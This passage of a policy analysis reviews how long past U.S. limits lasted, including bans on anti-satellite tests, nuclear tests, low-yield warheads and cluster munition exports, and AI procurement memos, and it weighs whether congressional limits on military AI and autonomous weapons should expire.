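In June the House had already adopted a stronger measure, an amendment by Representative George Brown that banned such tests unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had resumed its own. The vote was 229 to 193, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 178* (1985). The Senate preferred to let the president run as many tests as he liked after a certification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House* (1985). Congress enacted a ban that December in a catchall spending bill for fiscal 1986.

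The Pentagon soon found a gap in the wording. Peace Magazine reported a plan to have the missile home in on the heat of a star instead of a man-made object. A star is also an object in space, but the missile could not reach it. The Air Force flew two such tests in 1986. The flights tested the missile's sensor but could not show that it would hit a satellite.

The ban lasted because the House kept renewing it and the Soviet Union held to its own moratorium. A single Soviet test would have let Reagan end the ban. The House voted 229 to 188 for renewal in May 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rebuffs Reagan on Arms*. In the spring of 1988, Brown proposed making the ban indefinite. The House had been expected to agree but rejected the proposal by 205 votes to 197, and the yearly ban lapsed that fall.

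The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* reported that the administration had by then given up its plans to test, "discouraged by earlier congressional action". This is fairly good evidence that the ban had an independent effect. But the missile was also far over budget, and Soviet restraint had weakened the case for it, so the ban may only have ended a program that was already in trouble.

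Twenty years later the Navy modified the software of an interceptor built for missile defense and used it to destroy a failing American spy satellite. Even if Congress had kept a ban on testing "anti-satellite weapons" in force, it might not have covered that shot, because the interceptor's official purpose was to stop missiles. This problem is likely to be common with AI, because a software change can give an old system a new use.

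### Nuclear tests

The restriction on nuclear testing began as section 507 of *H R 5373*, Congress's energy and water appropriations act for fiscal 1993. It allowed money from any act, for 1993 "or for any other fiscal year", to pay for a nuclear test only if the section permitted the test. The permission changed over time:

- From October 1992 through June 1993, the United States could not test at all.
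- From July 1993 through September 1996, it could conduct up to 15 tests, mostly of warheads fitted with new safety features. The president first had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could stop the tests by joint resolution.
- After September 30, 1996, it could not test unless a foreign state did so after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted."

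The United States used none of the 15 tests, because President Clinton continued the moratorium in 1993. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. On a plain reading, India's test ended the American ban less than six years after Congress passed it. The law has no provision for restoring the ban once other countries stop testing.

Yet the United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume them. No test had followed by September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, says an underground blast in Nevada on September 30 used chemical explosives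 to improve detection of other countries' tests.

Most of this restraint must therefore have causes other than the 1992 ban. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes several possible ones. Successive presidents chose to continue the moratorium, even after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The weapons laboratories learned to check warheads with computer models and with subcritical experiments, which produce no nuclear yield and are allowed under the moratorium. The laboratories had run 34 such experiments by May 2024, and that August the head of the NNSA saw "no technical reasons" to test. The United States has also already conducted 1,054 tests, so a general return to testing could help Russia and China catch up. The ban probably helped start the moratorium, but nobody can show that the moratorium would have lasted without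 these other reasons.

In December 2025 Congress moved the nuclear testing ban to another part of the U.S. Code. The new section, *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), keeps the old wording and the 1996 date. Foreign tests since 1996 therefore still lift the ban, and the move almost certainly did not revive it. Congress could have revived it by changing the date.

A new date would have raised the question of what counts as a foreign test. The United States accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests, including one by China in June 2020. Kimball (2026) notes in *The CTBT at 30* that monitoring data on the Chinese event are inconclusive. The anti-satellite ban left the president to decide what counted, but the testing ban does not specify who decides. Any AI limit that ends when a rival deploys a similar system would need to settle the same question, and evidence could be even harder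 to obtain, because an autonomous drone can look the same from outside as a remotely piloted one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes requiring the head of the NNSA to certify a technical need before any test. Congress would also have time to react, because the laboratories would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test after a presidential order, long enough for at least two yearly spending bills. The president could shorten that period by declaring an emergency and waiving the rules that cause delays. Congress would not have the same time to react to a new AI targeting mode, which the Army could switch on in an afternoon.

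The same section of the Code has a second, more durable ban, which Congress wrote in 1993. It bars using money from any act "for any fiscal year" to maintain the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and it sets no condition for the ban to end. But the ban has rarely constrained the government, because the United States had already agreed in a 1963 treaty to stop atmospheric testing.

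### Low-yield warheads

In the fiscal 1994 NDAA, Congress made it US policy not to conduct research and development that "could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The House Armed Services Committee had argued that such weapons would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* (2018). The ban had no end date and did not depend on other countries' actions. Unlike the other precedents, it was a direct ban with no connection to spending, as Medalia points out in *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives* (2003).

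The ban on research that could lead to a low-yield nuclear weapon lasted ten years. In 2003 the administration of George W. Bush asked Congress to repeal it, arguing that small warheads might destroy deeply buried bunkers. The administration also said the ban had a "chilling effect" on the training of weapons scientists, because almost any study "could lead to" a weapon. AIP's *Senators Debate Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2003) reports that the Senate voted 51 to 43 against an amendment to keep the ban. The fiscal 2004 National Defense Authorization Act then repealed it.

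Party control explains much of the timing. Congress passed the ban when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, and repealed it when Republicans held all three. Republicans had also controlled both chambers for most of Clinton's presidency, but the ban survived. If the president opposes repeal, a statute without an end date can outlast a hostile Congress, but a yearly rider may not.

Congress gave up control gradually. The 2003 law still barred the energy secretary from starting engineering work on a low-yield weapon unless Congress specifically authorized it. Congress also provided $6 million for studies of new warhead concepts but withheld $4 million until a report on the stockpile arrived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*. In 2018 Congress weakened the engineering limit too, requiring only that the secretary request funding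 for the weapon, according to a note in the U.S. Code. That year the first Trump administration was planning a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and the Navy had deployed the warhead by early 2020.

It is hard to credit the research ban with stopping a weapon, because the government had already ended most work on new warheads when the Cold War ended, before 1993. The Congressional Research Service wrote in February 2018 that the United States had not designed a new low-yield warhead since the late 1980s. That period includes ten years with the ban and more than 14 without it.

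### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Congress has restricted the export of American cluster munitions since its appropriations act for fiscal 2008. The first version barred exports unless 99 percent of the bomblets worked. Later versions, which Congress has renewed in its yearly spending laws, allow no more than 1 percent to remain unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". The rule covers sales, military aid and export licenses, and it limits what the government may supply regardless of which account funds it.

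In July 2023 President Biden approved cluster artillery shells for Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ones. The Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35 percent, more than twice the limit. Mine-clearance teams have often reported rates of 10 to 30 percent for cluster munitions in the field. Biden used a power in the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 that lets a president provide aid despite other legal restrictions if he finds it vital to national security. About a week later the House voted 276 to 147 against a proposal to block the transfers.

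The 1 percent limit did not stop the shipment, but because it was exact, Biden had to override it openly and defend the choice. If the rule had banned only "unreliable" munitions, officials could have argued that the shells complied. The limit also continued to apply to other countries. If Congress set a maximum error rate for the Army's tool, a president might still waive it, but the public could learn that he had.

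Biden's waiver relied on a law passed more than 40 years before the export limit. Drafters who want a firm limit therefore have to look for waiver powers in other laws and expressly rule them out, as the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill does for certain semiconductors.

The limit's effect on other exports is uncertain. More than a hundred countries have joined a treaty against cluster munitions, and the last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, so there might have been few sales even without the limit.

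In 2008 the Pentagon adopted the same threshold for its own forces, promising that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It had not obtained enough replacements by November 2017, when it dropped the deadline in a new policy. The change did not require a vote in Congress, and Congress's own limit on exports stayed in place.

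### Memos and contracts

Executive procurement rules can disappear even faster. In September 2024 OMB issued M-24-18, the Biden administration's memo on how federal agencies should buy AI. Its main requirements were to apply to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, and three days later he told OMB to revise the memo within 60 days. OMB replaced it with M-25-22 on April 3, eleven days after the main requirements took effect.

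An agency that had rewritten its contract templates over the winter had to rewrite them again. OMB kept some of the old memo's aims, such as avoiding dependence on a single supplier. In 2022, Congress had required OMB to address matters such as privacy and security in AI contracts, which may help explain why the administration replaced the memo instead of withdrawing it. A statutory requirement to have rules can therefore last through a change of president, even if the rules are replaced.

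Executive policies can also last a long time. Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomous weapons since 2012, through three changes of president and one major revision. The Pentagon had little reason to get rid of it, because the Pentagon wrote it and it forbids no type of weapon outright.

Contract terms can change within days. OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened their surveillance terms three days after reaching their agreement. They could loosen them just as quickly, and the public might not find out.

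| Limit | Form | In force | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite tests against objects in space | Funding ban, renewed yearly | December 1985 to fall 1988 | Expired after the House narrowly refused to make it indefinite |
| Underground nuclear tests | Funding condition and direct ban, no end date | October 1992 to May 1998 | India's test met the exit condition |
| Ability to test in the atmosphere | Funding ban, no end date | Since November 1993 | Nothing so far |
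| Low-yield warhead research | Direct ban, no end date | November 1993 to November 2003 | Repealed under a new president and majority |
| Cluster munition exports | Direct ban in spending laws, renewed yearly | Since December 2007 | Waived for Ukraine in 2023 |
| Pentagon's own use of cluster munitions | Department policy | 2008 to 2017, before its main deadline | Replaced by the department |
| M-24-18 on buying AI | White House memo | September 2024 to April 2025 | Replaced under a new president |
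| OpenAI's first surveillance terms | Contract | February 27 to March 2, 2026 | Amended by the parties |

The limits that lasted longest generally blocked things the government had little wish to do. Atmospheric nuclear testing, for example, has had almost no supporters for decades, while the cluster munition limit did not hold when a president badly wanted an exception. City bans on police technology follow a similar pattern. New Orleans loosened its facial recognition ban within two years, during a surge in violent crime. The Pentagon strongly wants autonomous weapons, so a strict limit on them would probably face pressure from the start.

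### Whether AI limits should expire

Some supporters of AI limits want Congress to include a sunset clause, which sets a date for the limits to expire. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, it could initially set them to expire after one to two years. Congress would then have to review the rules soon and could fix problems the Pentagon had run into.

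The drafting errors in the 2026 bills, such as the outdated computing threshold in Foushee's amendment, are a reason to give such provisions an end date, because somebody would then have to reread them. Congress re-enacted the nuclear testing ban 27 years after it had stopped working, which suggests that nobody had to decide whether the country still wanted a ban. A temporary rule is also easier to pass, because members who doubt it can accept a trial period.

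The main objection to limits that expire is that they are hard to restore. Once a ban lapses, a department that opposed it doesn't need to do anything, while supporters need a majority in both chambers to renew it, or two-thirds if the president vetoes the renewal. Meanwhile, the Army can sign contracts, train soldiers on the new system and build its plans around it, which makes a new ban more expensive.

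The older cases support this objection, though not conclusively. Congress did not bring back the ban on the F-15 missile after 1988. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive missile tests against satellites, but a later president can withdraw that promise. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 through 2010 and did not restore the ban on research on low-yield warheads. But neither the missile nor a new warhead was in development, so Congress had less reason to restore the bans.

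A funding rider can last for many years even though Congress must renew it annually. Congress has kept the riders on medical marijuana and on dealings with China for more than a decade. Staff can copy a rider from the previous year's bill, and a stopgap bill normally extends the old conditions along with the money. An NDAA rule with a sunset clause is not extended automatically in this way, although Congress passes an NDAA every year and could use it to renew the rule.

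The length of the trial period also matters because Congress needs evidence before it votes again. The fiscal 2026 NDAA gives the Pentagon until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A one-year rule enacted at the end of 2026 would expire before those assessments were due, while a two-year rule would leave Congress most of a year to study them. Congress has also set end dates for the bodies that could supply such evidence. The steering committee on advanced AI ends on December 31, 2027, and the team responsible for the assessments ends three years later.

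Congress can avoid much of the problem by making the permission expire instead of the ban. Senator Gillibrand's bill does this by limiting authorizations for autonomous weapons to three years. The Pentagon would have to return with evidence when an authorization expired, and if Congress did nothing, the ban would apply again. But a deadlocked Congress could take a reliable weapon away from soldiers in the middle of a war. The Senate's draft NDAA reduces that risk by letting Pentagon officials renew three-year approvals themselves, but the department would then be judging its own weapons.

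Different parts of a law could also have different end dates. A computing threshold or a required error rate may be out of date in two years, so Congress has good reason to let it expire and replace it. A ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon does not depend on how capable this year's models are, so it should stay in force until Congress repeals it.
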